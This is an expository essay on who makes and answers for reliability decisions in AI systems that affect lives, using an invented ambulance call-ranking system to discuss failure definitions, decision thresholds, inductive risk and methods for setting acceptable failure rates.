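# Accountability for reliability decisions in AI-operated systems that affect human lives

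## What a reliability decision is and who takes it

A reliability decision is a choice about how much failure to tolerate in an AI system, which errors are preferable to others, what takes over when the system breaks down, or how much testing is enough before the public is exposed to it. Organisations that use AI in transport, energy, health care and manufacturing need someone to make these decisions because no such system works every time. Whoever is accountable for a decision must answer for how often the system fails and what its failures do to people. Roughly, this means owing an explanation to people who can judge the decision and impose consequences. Engineering supplies the methods for measuring failure, but whether anyone may impose the risk of failure on others is a question for ethics and law.

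### The system and the people around it

An AI-operated system is a service or machine in which an AI system takes or shapes the operating decisions, together with the people and organisations around it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats a deployed AI system as a working whole of data, software, tools, memory, human oversight and links to other systems. In one of its examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated repair procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The definition used here is wide so that it covers such cases, where the repair is wrong although no single part seems to have failed. Engineers call such a system sociotechnical because its behaviour depends jointly on technology, people, organisations and rules.

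The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it to use, the operator attends to it while it runs, and the affected person is anyone whose life it touches. These roles can overlap, as when someone behind the wheel of a partly automated car is both operator and affected person.

The running example is an invented ambulance service. A software company, the developer, sells the service an AI system that ranks emergency calls. The service is the deployer, and its call handlers are the operators. The affected people are the callers, the patients, and everybody else waiting in the queue. The service receives 100,000 calls a year, of which 2,000 are life-threatening. For each call, the system estimates the probability that a life is in danger, and it marks the call urgent when the estimate exceeds a chosen number, the decision threshold. A miss is a life-threatening call that the system doesn't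 mark urgent. A false alarm is a call that it marks urgent although no life is in danger. Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms.

| Calls per year | Setting A (lower threshold) | Setting B (higher threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening calls marked urgent | 1,960 | 1,900 |
| Misses | 40 | 100 |
| False alarms | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| All calls marked urgent | 9,960 | 4,900 |

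Settings A and B use the same software and differ only in their threshold. Setting A misses 2% of life-threatening calls, and about four in five of the calls it flags as urgent are false alarms. Setting B misses 5% of life-threatening calls, and about three in five of the calls it flags are false alarms.

### Failure, reliability and safety

Lin and Zhang (2025) report in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* that international standards bodies define reliability as a system's ability to perform its required functions, under stated conditions, for a stated time. Engineers usually express it as a probability, which nobody can compute until someone has specified the functions, the conditions and the time.

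In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has studied software accidents for some forty years, treats a failure as the non-performance of an intended function, so it exists only relative to a requirement that someone has specified or assumed. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because no one designed them to stop a car in that distance. Engineers have long accepted that somebody must decide what counts as a failure. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency NIST, leaves that decision to the reliability engineer and the relevant customer.

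Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and Leveson's main point is that reliability neither guarantees it nor is necessary for it. A chemical plant that turns out its product every day while leaking poison into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that inspects underground mines. Its engineers concentrated on making it retrace its path and land safely after a fault such as a lost signal. If the drone turned back on every second flight, it would be unreliable for inspections, but it would hurt nobody.

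Accidents can happen even when every component does its job. The legs of the Mars Polar Lander produced spurious signals as they unfolded, as expected. The onboard software treated the signals as touchdown, as specified, and shut off the descent engines too early. More reliable legs or software would not have saved the craft, because the fault lay in how the designers had specified the two to work together.

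In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson goes further and writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She bases this on hundreds of accident reports, none of which, she says, involved faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. Her evidence is an expert's experience rather than a systematic sample, and she is also arguing for her own method of hazard analysis. A learned model can also get a case wrong when its requirements are sound. Still, if she is even roughly right, the people who write the requirements influence safety more than the people who implement them. A proposed standard on AI reliability assessment, published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, also separates reliability from safety, stating that such an assessment does not establish whether an output is correct, fair or safe.

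### The arithmetic of failure

The simplest model of reliability assumes that a working system is equally likely to fail in any hour, however long it has already run. If λ (lambda) is that constant failure rate, the probability of surviving to time t without a failure is

R(t) = exp(−λt).

The average time to failure is then 1/λ. If the server behind the call-ranking system crashes on average once every 1,000 hours, it has a 98% chance of getting through a day without crashing, but only a 49% chance of getting through 30 days. "98% reliable" therefore means little without a time period. NIST recommends the model for the long middle part of a product's life, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in.

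When a series of steps succeeds only if every step does, its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. If each of twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole series succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95^20). For the series to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

Multiplication works only if the steps fail independently, and the same is true of backups. Two independent ranking systems that each miss 5% of life-threatening calls would both miss 0.25% of them. If the second system is a copy of the first, the two may miss the same calls, in which case the backup adds almost nothing. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of independence.

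In 2025 the constant-rate model also seemed to fit AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) analysed results that the research organisation METR had gathered on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need explained them well. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of the two-hour ones. The same agent would reach 99% only on tasks of about fifty seconds or less.

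Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord found convincing a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, which indicated that failure rates fall as a task proceeds. Two curves fitted the data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time differed by a factor of twenty.

Then Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such curves cannot show that the failure rate falls within a task. Agents fail the hard tasks early, which leaves the easier ones, so the average rate can fall even when the rate within each task is constant or rising. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The task was artificial, so the size of the effect may not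 carry over to real work. But multiplying the success rates of separately tested steps could well overestimate the success rate on a long task. A deployer who needs a 99% success rate on a long job has to test that job at that length, because extrapolation from easier data can miss by an order of magnitude.

### Seven kinds of decision

The table sorts reliability decisions into seven kinds and applies each to the ambulance service. The last two columns are a judgement about common practice, based on engineering handbooks and case reports, because there seems to be no survey of how often organisations record such choices.

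| Decision | In the ambulance service | Who usually takes it | What record usually exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | Is a ten-minute delay to a stroke call a miss? | Developer, sometimes with the deployer | A metric in a test plan, seldom with reasons |
| Target rate | How many misses a year are tolerable? | A regulator in older safety-critical industries, elsewhere the developer's or deployer's managers | Explicit where regulators set it, otherwise often only implied by the release |
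| Balance of misses and false alarms | Setting A or setting B? | Developer, through a default that the deployer may change | A number in a settings file |
| Permitted operating conditions | Which languages, call types and volumes? | Developer on paper, deployer in daily use | Product documentation |
| Redundancy and fallback | Who or what ranks the calls if the AI cannot? | Developer by design, deployer by staffing | Design documents and budgets |
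| Conduct when degraded | Stop, carry on, or serve some callers first? | Deployer through procedures, operator where these run out | Procedures, with improvised choices at best in a log |
| Evidence for release and withdrawal | How long a trial, and how many misses end the service? | Developer and deployer, with a regulator for products such as medical devices | A release approval, less often a rule for withdrawal |

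The same behaviour can be a success or a defect, depending on how failure is defined. Companies testing self-driving cars in California report "disengagements", meaning exits from autonomous mode, and Pan and colleagues analyse 479 of them as failure events. Under this definition, a car that hands over to its safety driver out of caution has failed. Yet they also say that a generative system behaves reliably when it notices a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a human. Both conventions are defensible. For the ambulance service, a developer who counts every referral to a call handler as a failure will build a system that refers fewer calls.

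Practice on target rates varies greatly between industries. US aviation authorities aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*). For AI products, the company tends to make the choice itself. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) write in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* that product managers and internal governance teams have traditionally assessed the reliability of these products. They give no data for this, but it is plausible, and it would mean that people with commercial duties settle many of these questions.

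People can easily mistake a record of a decision's outcome for a record of the decision. The threshold behind setting A is a number in a file that anybody with access can look up, but the file does not show who chose the number, what alternatives that person considered, or whether anyone at the ambulance service knew there was a choice. The extreme case is a default that the deployer never changes. The developer may have meant it as a placeholder and the deployer may have taken it for expert advice, in which case neither thinks it made the decision that leads to 40 or 100 missed emergencies a year.

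Members of the profession that will use a tool can instead take several of the decisions in the table themselves. Farrell and colleagues describe a prototype for sorting patients in emergency departments in which clinicians specified the rules that the system applies, in a form that others can inspect. A clinician keeps the final judgement on each patient.

A fallback decision settles what the system may do when it is unsure. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on building products with machine learning, leaves this decision to the system's designer, who may have the system switch to a backup component or bring in a human. The mine drone can land without harming anyone. An ambulance service has no such safe state. If the ranking stops on a busy night, calls keep coming and handlers must still work through them in some order. Taking them first come, first served can put a patient in cardiac arrest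 behind one with a sprained ankle. If the deployer has written no procedure, the handler on shift must choose the order alone and within seconds. Leveson observes that people praise operators who depart from procedure when the result is good and punish them as unreliable when it is bad.

The more reliable a product is, the harder it becomes to gather the failures needed to prove its reliability before release, a difficulty NIST calls a paradox. A one-week trial of the ambulance system would contain about 38 life-threatening calls. Setting A would miss roughly one of them and setting B roughly two, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. Somebody must decide whether to spend months on the trial or go live on weaker evidence. For new medical devices, according to the same textbook chapter, the US Food and Drug Administration requires offline tests of the model, a clinical trial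 of the whole product, and proof of sound engineering practice.

Affected people do not appear in the table's third column. NIST advises in its AI risk management framework that a broad set of interested parties should inform the decision to deploy, but consulting them does not change who makes it.

### What AI changes

Some of the difficulty predates AI. Leveson cites an estimate that an aircraft collision-avoidance system has 10^40 possible states, which is too many to test exhaustively. But classical reliability engineering could at least start from a list of parts and the known ways each part breaks. Such a list is hard to write for a learned model, because no one has specified its behaviour case by case. The textbook advice is to treat every model as an unreliable component and design the rest of the system around its mistakes. Farrell and colleagues regard assurance as an unresolved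 problem for autonomous systems in general.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years and found that reliability improved far less than accuracy. They assessed reliability by consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, the models' ability to predict their own failures, and severity of harm. An average success rate can hide differences in reliability. An agent that always fails on the same known tasks can have the same score as one that fails at random, but operators can plan around only the first.

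A system's behaviour also shifts after release. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a model that judges the mood of social media posts and gets worse as slang changes. Updates change behaviour too, and Pan and colleagues argue that evidence gathered on one configuration may no longer apply when the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow changes. Suppose the ambulance service's supplier installs a new model but keeps the same threshold. The new model's probability estimates will differ, so the threshold will give a different balance of misses and false alarms, possibly without anyone at the ambulance service noticing.

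The requirement is often vague too. A pump has to move a set number of litres an hour, but Lin and Zhang describe the intended function of generative systems as producing trustworthy, safe and contextually appropriate output, which leaves whoever applies those words to decide almost everything about what they require. The philosophical abstract *Reliability in Context* (2023) argues that reliability is relative to a goal, and that the goal of a system such as ChatGPT is hard to identify.

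Even for ranking emergency calls, which sounds like a much clearer task, the figure of 2,000 life-threatening calls depends on how the service defines a threat to life. It might count only patients who would have died without an ambulance, or every patient whom a hospital later treated for a suspected stroke. The total would probably be higher under the second rule, and the number of misses at settings A and B might be too, even though the software had marked the same calls.

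## Is reliability engineering value-neutral?

When two definitions of a threat to life give the same software different numbers of misses, somebody has to choose between them, because no measurement can settle the choice. One can accept this and still think the rest of reliability engineering is neutral, with engineers measuring how often things fail and managers or regulators deciding what to do about it. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, suspects that few professional risk assessors would object to neutrality as an ideal, but most philosophers of science do. Brown, who reviewed recent defences of value-free science and thinks they generally fail, describes a near consensus that the ideal is untenable. The best-known argument against it concerns inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

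### The argument from inductive risk

The classic statement is six pages long. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Evidence never proves a claim completely.
2. Anyone who accepts a claim must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
4. How bad it would be to be wrong is a value judgment.

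It follows that people make value judgments whenever they accept a claim on evidence.

For example, a full year's record of 40 misses in 2,000 life-threatening calls might support the claim that setting A of the ambulance system misses about 2% of such calls. By the usual 95% standard, that record is compatible with a true rate between about 1.4% and 2.7%, and next year's callers may differ from this year's. More data would narrow the range but not eliminate it, so at some point the service has to decide that it knows enough.

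Rudner shows that how sure we need to be depends on the stakes by comparing two claims from factory quality control, that a drug doesn't contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Everyone would want to be surer about the drug. Statistical conventions such as the 95% standard don't remove the choice of how sure to be, and Rudner quotes a textbook of the time whose author lists the usual levels and adds that there is "nothing sacred" about them. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously put the question that way.

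Rudner claims that even a perfect scientist would need values. He does not rely on the observation that scientists are human and have prejudices. He thought an argument from prejudice was weak, because a defender of neutrality can answer that scientists should try harder.

Engineers adjust to the stakes in the same way when they choose a safety factor, the ratio between the load a part can bear and the greatest load they expect it to carry. A cable that breaks at ten tonnes and should never carry more than one has a safety factor of ten. Tests and calculations can show how the chance of a break falls as the factor rises, but not how high the factor should be. Extra margin adds expense and weight, and whether it is worth having depends on what the cable carries. Most people would want more margin for a passenger lift than for a crate of gravel. The ambulance service makes a similar choice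 when it decides how many spare call handlers to roster in case the AI system goes down.

Rudner was concerned with the decision to accept or reject a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found the same kind of risk in earlier decisions about method, the classification of data and the interpretation of results. Her best example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978 and regulators relied on for years. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times. In the middle-dose group, they found tumours in 20 of 50 animals the first time, 27 in 1980 and 9 in 1990. For the 1990 reading, a contractor assembled seven pathologists at the paper industry's request. They couldn't agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result.

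Pathologists who class every doubtful slide as harmless will raise fewer false alarms but miss more cancers than those who class every doubtful slide as cancer. Douglas argues that pathologists who can foresee how each error would affect public health or industry have to weigh those consequences. Only a better experiment can reduce both errors at once, and a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

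People shape the data for AI systems in a similar way. Before anyone can count the ambulance system's misses, someone has to label past calls as life-threatening or not. If the labellers mark doubtful calls as not life-threatening, recorded misses will probably fall, and managers who read the test report will think the system is more reliable than it is for callers.

### The decision threshold

In the ambulance system, the decision threshold is an explicit number that sets how much evidence is sufficient. A short calculation relates this threshold to how bad each of the two errors is. Let p be the probability that a caller's life is in danger, and let C_M and C_F be the total harm, of every kind, from a miss and a false alarm respectively. We assume that a correct decision causes no harm.

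| | Life in danger (probability p) | No life in danger (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| System marks the call urgent | 0 | C_F |
| System does not mark it urgent | C_M | 0 |

The usual rule for such choices is to take the action with the best expected result, which Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls the Bayes criterion. Marking the call urgent has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_F, and not marking it has an expected cost of pC_M. The system should therefore mark the call urgent when

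pC_M > (1 − p)C_F,

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the system should act above a probability of 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, it should act above 5%, and if a miss is 99 times as bad, above 1%. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so nobody has to put a price on a life to set it, though regulators often use such a price, the "value of a statistical life", when they compare deaths with money.

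The calculation also works backwards, from a setting to the values it implies. Setting B produces 60 more misses a year than setting A and 5,000 fewer false alarms. Preferring B therefore implies that one miss is no worse than about 83 false alarms (5,000 ÷ 60), while preferring A implies that it is at least that bad. The threshold formula gives the same ratio. The two settings differ on 5,060 calls, of which 60, or about 1.2%, are life-threatening, and 1.2% is the right threshold for someone who thinks a miss is about 83 times as bad as a false alarm.

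The person who chose setting B may never have thought about any of this, but the effect on callers is the same as if someone had decided that 84 false alarms are worse than one missed emergency.

The ratio depends partly on facts. Suppose, using invented figures, that one miss in ten leads to a death, and so does one false alarm in a thousand, because it ties up an ambulance that somebody else needs. A manager who counts only deaths would rate a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm and choose setting A, which would prevent six deaths a year and cause five. If two managers disagree about the death rates, they can check the records, but they can't use the records to decide whether to count only deaths. A manager who also counts the hours that patients with broken hips spend on the floor while crews attend to false alarms might choose setting B based on the same figures.

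The formula assumes that every false alarm does the same harm, but an unnecessary trip wastes some fuel on a quiet night and may lead to a death when every crew is out. It also uses totals, which don't show whose calls the system misses, and error rates can differ between groups of callers. If the service has crews for only 5,000 urgent calls a year, it can't choose setting A, and whoever decided the budget has already made most of the judgment.

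Even the rule of minimising expected cost is a choice. Jeffrey discusses an alternative, minimax, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Since a miss is worse than a false alarm, a system following minimax would mark all 100,000 calls urgent, making the ranking useless. Jeffrey considers minimax far too pessimistic as a general rule, but concedes that maximum caution is sometimes right and that nobody has a good account of when.

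### Can experts leave the values to others?

Jeffrey agrees that the right standard of evidence depends on the stakes, and concludes that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample give some probability that the whole batch is free of active virus, and that probability may be high enough for inoculating a pet monkey but too low for inoculating a child. Jeffrey thinks the scientist should therefore report the probability, rather than declare the batch safe, and let the vet and the physician each decide.

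Rudner had anticipated this argument. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept claims about probabilities any more than other claims, though he counted the objection among the strongest against his view. MacGillivray adds that the probability itself can reflect any doubt about it. Jeffrey's side seems to have the stronger argument, because a person can bet at given odds without believing that the odds are exactly right.

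Douglas's point about earlier choices is harder to answer, because other people have already classified the doubtful slides and picked the model by the time a probability reaches the decision-maker. MacGillivray answers that those people can run the analysis under every reasonable choice and report how much the results vary. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise governments must make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because they have to choose how to express their results.

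A developer can partly follow Jeffrey by selling a system that outputs probabilities and letting each ambulance service choose its own threshold. Jeffrey's reasoning supports this, because a false alarm does more harm in a rural district, where it takes a crew away for two hours, than in a city with another ambulance nearby. A single factory setting would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

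Having the system report a probability instead of a decision only moves the judgment from the developer to the deployer. Each emergency call still has to be marked urgent or not within seconds, by a rule that somebody chose beforehand. Replacing the threshold with a ranked list for the call handlers doesn't help, because the service has a limited number of crews, and the point on the list where they run out is also a threshold. Similarly, a self-driving car that detects what may be a pedestrian can't report a probability of 3% and wait for instructions. Jeffrey allowed that a scientist might instead make a separate decision for each use, which is a fair description of what the designers of an automated system do.

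Isaac Levi's *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1960, reprinted in 1984) defends the view that scientists can accept hypotheses without consulting their preferences, and so remain neutral. Audi's *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (1982) sets out and builds on the reasoning that accepting a hypothesis is different from acting on it for some practical purpose. A researcher could adopt a rule such as "accept nothing with a probability below 99%" out of a concern for truth alone. Audi writes that "one may embrace before one is ready to trust." In his version of the drug example, a scientist accepts that the drug isn't toxic but plans further tests and, for the time being, opposes its general use.

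This account is plausible for research, where years may pass before anybody acts on a finding, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether the ambulance system goes live on Monday. Audi himself treats whether to put the drug into general use as a question for a responsible moral agent, and whether to go live is the same kind of question. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, argues that an ideally rational scientist is not forced to use moral values in a way that defeats the ideal of neutrality, but ought to use them in some cases, even in pure science.

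MacGillivray defends neutrality for only part of risk analysis. He calls it "ludicrous" to suppose that the whole could be free of values, and accepts that they shape which risks to prioritise, which remedies to consider and which criteria to decide by. He wants to keep them out of the stage in between, where assessors weigh evidence, estimate quantities and select models with the sole aim of matching reality.

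MacGillivray's main complaint is that Rudner's picture of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis fits risk regulation badly. Regulators want to know how large a risk is and what each possible response would achieve, and seldom ask simply whether something is safe. They can't judge how much harm an error would do until they have listed the possible responses. Overestimating the risk of a flood does little harm if the response is a better evacuation plan, but a great deal if the response is to resettle a town. It isn't obvious which choice is more cautious, either. MacGillivray objects that Douglas and others describe excessive regulation mainly as a cost to industry, although protective measures can also kill, as when airbags that protect adults kill children.

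Much of this is good advice for the ambulance service. If the developer quietly inflates every probability to be safe, the service can't set a sensible threshold, because it doesn't know how much the developer has added. The advice is harder to carry out, because MacGillivray admits that a full analysis of uncertainty takes a lot of time and money. He says the effort should match the scale of the problem, so somebody has to judge how much the problem matters before deciding how much analysis to do.

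The dispute over whether values belong in estimating a probability is still open, but it matters less for reliability decisions than it first appears. Jeffrey, Levi and MacGillivray all try to protect science, or a part of it, from moral judgments, but none of them claims that a decision to put a dangerous product into use could be made without such judgments.

### Choosing which harms to count

Inductive risk exists only because people are uncertain. If the ambulance service knew for sure which callers were dying, it would need no threshold. It would still have to decide which harms to track, and that decision also depends on values.

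Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, make this case from within engineering. The "triplet" is the standard set of questions in risk analysis: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They hold that hazards are real, since corrosive chemicals and unstable slopes can do damage whether or not an analyst has noticed them, but that analysts must decide how to divide the world into hazards. A chemical store might explode, pollute the groundwater, slowly poison its neighbours or set off failures in the plant next door. An analyst has to decide which of these to study and whether to treat them as one hazard or several. The analyst can't use probability to make that decision, because probabilities can only be assigned to events that someone has already picked out.

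They call this selection political because people make it to serve human purposes and it affects how others live, not because it involves party politics. The word may seem too strong when the facts leave little to argue about, as with a hazard that is very unlikely to hurt anyone. It fits better when the people who draw up the list differ from those who would suffer from an omission.

The ambulance figures, for example, count only misses and false alarms, both defined by danger to life. They leave out the old man who waits nine hours in pain with a broken hip, crashes caused by ambulances speeding to false alarms, and people who stop calling because nobody came the last time. An engineer could measure all of these, and including them might make one setting look better than the other for reasons the current figures don't show.

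The word "risk" may itself favour one side. Troxell and colleagues cite the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argues that once people call something a risk, rather than a danger or a hazard, they open the way to long studies during which it stays in place, while those who object have to prove that it is unacceptable. This benefits anyone who profits from delay. Requiring proof of safety first can also harm people. MacGillivray mentions strict testing requirements for new drugs, which protect the public from unknown side effects but harm patients who urgently need the drugs. Deciding who should have to prove what therefore also requires judging which error is worse.

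### Values in a reliability score

Both kinds of judgment appear in the twelve metrics for AI agents that Rabanser and colleagues published in 2026. The metrics are precise enough to compute, which makes the value judgments in them easy to find.

The safety score is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those breaches, then subtracting the result from 1. A low-severity breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, so one high-severity breach counts as much as four low-severity ones. An agent with low-severity breaches in four tasks out of 100 scores 0.99, the same as an agent with a high-severity breach in one. If a low-severity breach counted as 0.01 instead, the first agent would score 0.9996 and look much safer than the second.

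These weights are an exchange rate, like the one implied by settings A and B. A ratio of four to one may be reasonable for the simulated airline customer service in which the team tested safety, where the most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount. It would be far too low for an ambulance service that might regard a missed cardiac arrest as at least 83 times as bad as a wasted trip.

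The team also had to choose what to count. In the airline tasks, they looked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, failures to check identity and giving in to customers who tried to get round company policy. They left deliberate attacks out of the study. Their measure of consistent outcomes gives the top score both to an agent that succeeds at a task every time and to one that fails every time, because they wanted to measure reliability separately from ability.

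Rabanser and colleagues' most important choice is to leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They reason that including safety in the average could obscure rare disasters, since an agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They prefer to treat safety as a hard constraint. In effect, they hold that no gain in consistency can make up for a loss of safety, which is a moral position and a sensible one. But a buyer who reads only the overall score learns nothing about how much damage the agent does when it fails. The researchers acknowledge that their metrics reflect "subjective design choices" and that other contexts may call for other weights.

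The findings show why the choice of metrics matters. The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, and ran each one five times on every task. The small gain in overall reliability was uneven. It was moderate on the 26 airline tasks and barely visible on 165 general-assistant tasks that involved browsing the web and handling files. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Most coped well with simulated technical faults, yet many did worse when the instructions were merely reworded. Safety improved more clearly, as the newest models broke far fewer rules. A reader could thus see either clear progress or stagnation in the same study, depending on whether they care most about rule-breaking or about getting the same result every time.

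Jeffrey's proposal to report probabilities and leave the decision to others works only if the probabilities are good. Recent models have become noticeably better calibrated, meaning that they succeed on closer to 80% of the tasks to which they assign 80% confidence. But on the general-assistant tasks, their confidence scores have not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and the scores of some of the most recent models have become worse at it. A deployer who sets a threshold on these scores will let through many of the errors that the threshold was meant to stop.

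The study doesn't cover models released since mid-2026, and it used only two sets of tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score at best measures performance on a particular dataset and problem, and that any larger conclusion needs further assumptions. A company that puts an agent in charge of real bookings because it did well on 26 simulated ones has decided that those assumptions are safe enough, which is the kind of decision Rudner described.

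### Arbitrary, biased or merely subjective?

A decision is value-laden if nobody can make it well without judging what matters. Engineers may take the term as an accusation, because it is easily confused with several worse things.

A decision is arbitrary if nobody has a reason for it. A default threshold that the deployer never looked at may well be arbitrary. A threshold that the service chose after comparing deaths, delays and its patients' wishes is just as value-laden but not arbitrary. People can also criticise such a choice for inconsistency. If the service configures its software to accept at most 83 false alarms to prevent one miss, but trains its call handlers to accept 500, it ought to be able to explain the difference.

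Bias distorts the answer to a question of fact. Douglas insists that values may help to decide how much evidence to demand, but must never count as evidence. A manager's dislike of misses is a good reason to prefer setting A, but it isn't evidence that setting A misses only 40 calls. It would be bias if the developer's contract paid a bonus for fewer than 50 misses and the developer's staff started labelling doubtful calls as harmless to earn it. Douglas supports blinding as a protection against bias, although the pathologists in the dioxin study could recognise the higher doses from other damage to the liver. The ambulance service could ask clinicians to label past calls without showing them how the software had ranked those calls.

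Even an unbiased value judgment can be made by the wrong person. Dressel treats this worry as separate from bias, because experts who build their values into their results take decisions away from the people who rely on them. MacGillivray asks what moral or political authority scientists would have to do so. This objection is about who makes the judgment, so it would make little sense if no judgment were needed.

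A merely subjective preference, such as one for tea over coffee, needs no defence, but whether moral judgments can be objectively correct is an old dispute. Audi notes that it is highly controversial whether there is an objective method for assessing them. The argument from inductive risk works on either view, since it requires only that some errors are worse than others and that people can give reasons for thinking so. Rudner wanted to revise the idea of objectivity rather than give it up. He thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about which value judgments they have made and could have made instead, and that ignoring these judgments leaves part of the method "scientifically out of control". Following Rudner, the ambulance service would record next to the threshold that setting B allows 60 more misses a year in order to avoid 5,000 false alarms, and who thought this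 worthwhile.

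## How an acceptable rate of failure is set

If the ambulance service writes down that avoiding 5,000 false alarms was worth 60 more misses a year, someone will ask why. Regulators and engineers usually answer such questions by putting a price on risk, by setting a limit on any one person's risk, or by requiring a system to do at least as well as people. Each method relies on a moral assumption to produce a number, and the same system can pass under one method and fail under another.

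### Pricing the risk of death

Cost-benefit analysis needs a price for reducing the risk of death. US agencies use the "value of a statistical life", which economists estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that figure for analyses with a 2025 base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes rise.

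Setting A of the ambulance system sends 5,000 more ambulances to false alarms each year than setting B, which costs an extra $2 million if each trip costs $400. Setting A also misses 60 fewer callers. If one in ten missed callers dies, it prevents six deaths, at about $333,000 each. The department's figure is more than 40 times as high, so by this method the service should choose A.

The answer is less certain because false alarms can also cause deaths by tying up crews. At the rate assumed earlier, one death per thousand false alarms, A saves only one life on balance, at a cost of $2 million, which is still far below $14.2 million. At one death per 800 false alarms, however, A causes more deaths than it prevents, so no value of life could justify it. The service would learn more from studying how often all its crews are busy at once than from debating the dollar value of a life.

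The method also gives no reason to stop at A. A miss with a one-in-ten chance of death would cost $1.42 million, so by the threshold formula the service should send an ambulance whenever the chance that a life is in danger exceeds about 1 in 3,550. The service would run out of ambulances long before reaching that threshold, and a false alarm would then cost much more than $400.

Cost-benefit analysis assumes that a tiny risk to everyone is as bad as a large risk to a few if the expected deaths are equal. It also assumes that what people would pay for their safety is a fair measure of what it is worth. Because poorer people can pay less, agencies generally use one figure for everybody to avoid valuing poorer people's lives less. Even a single figure is open to dispute. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value the life of anyone under 18 at twice that of an adult,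 and abandoned the policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. Research can show what parents pay for their children's safety, but it can't settle whether a regulator should count a child's death as worse than an adult's.

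The weakness of cost-benefit analysis is that it puts a price on risk without limiting it, so it will permit almost any risk to a few people if the benefits are large enough.

### Limiting the risk to each person

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, judges risks by a person's yearly chance of being killed. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers, and a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public on whom others impose it "in the wider interest of society". HSE regards a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable, which roughly means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

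The upper limits rest on the moral assumption that every individual has an unconditional right to some level of protection, whatever others would gain by ignoring it. Below those limits, HSE compares costs and benefits but gives extra weight to safety.

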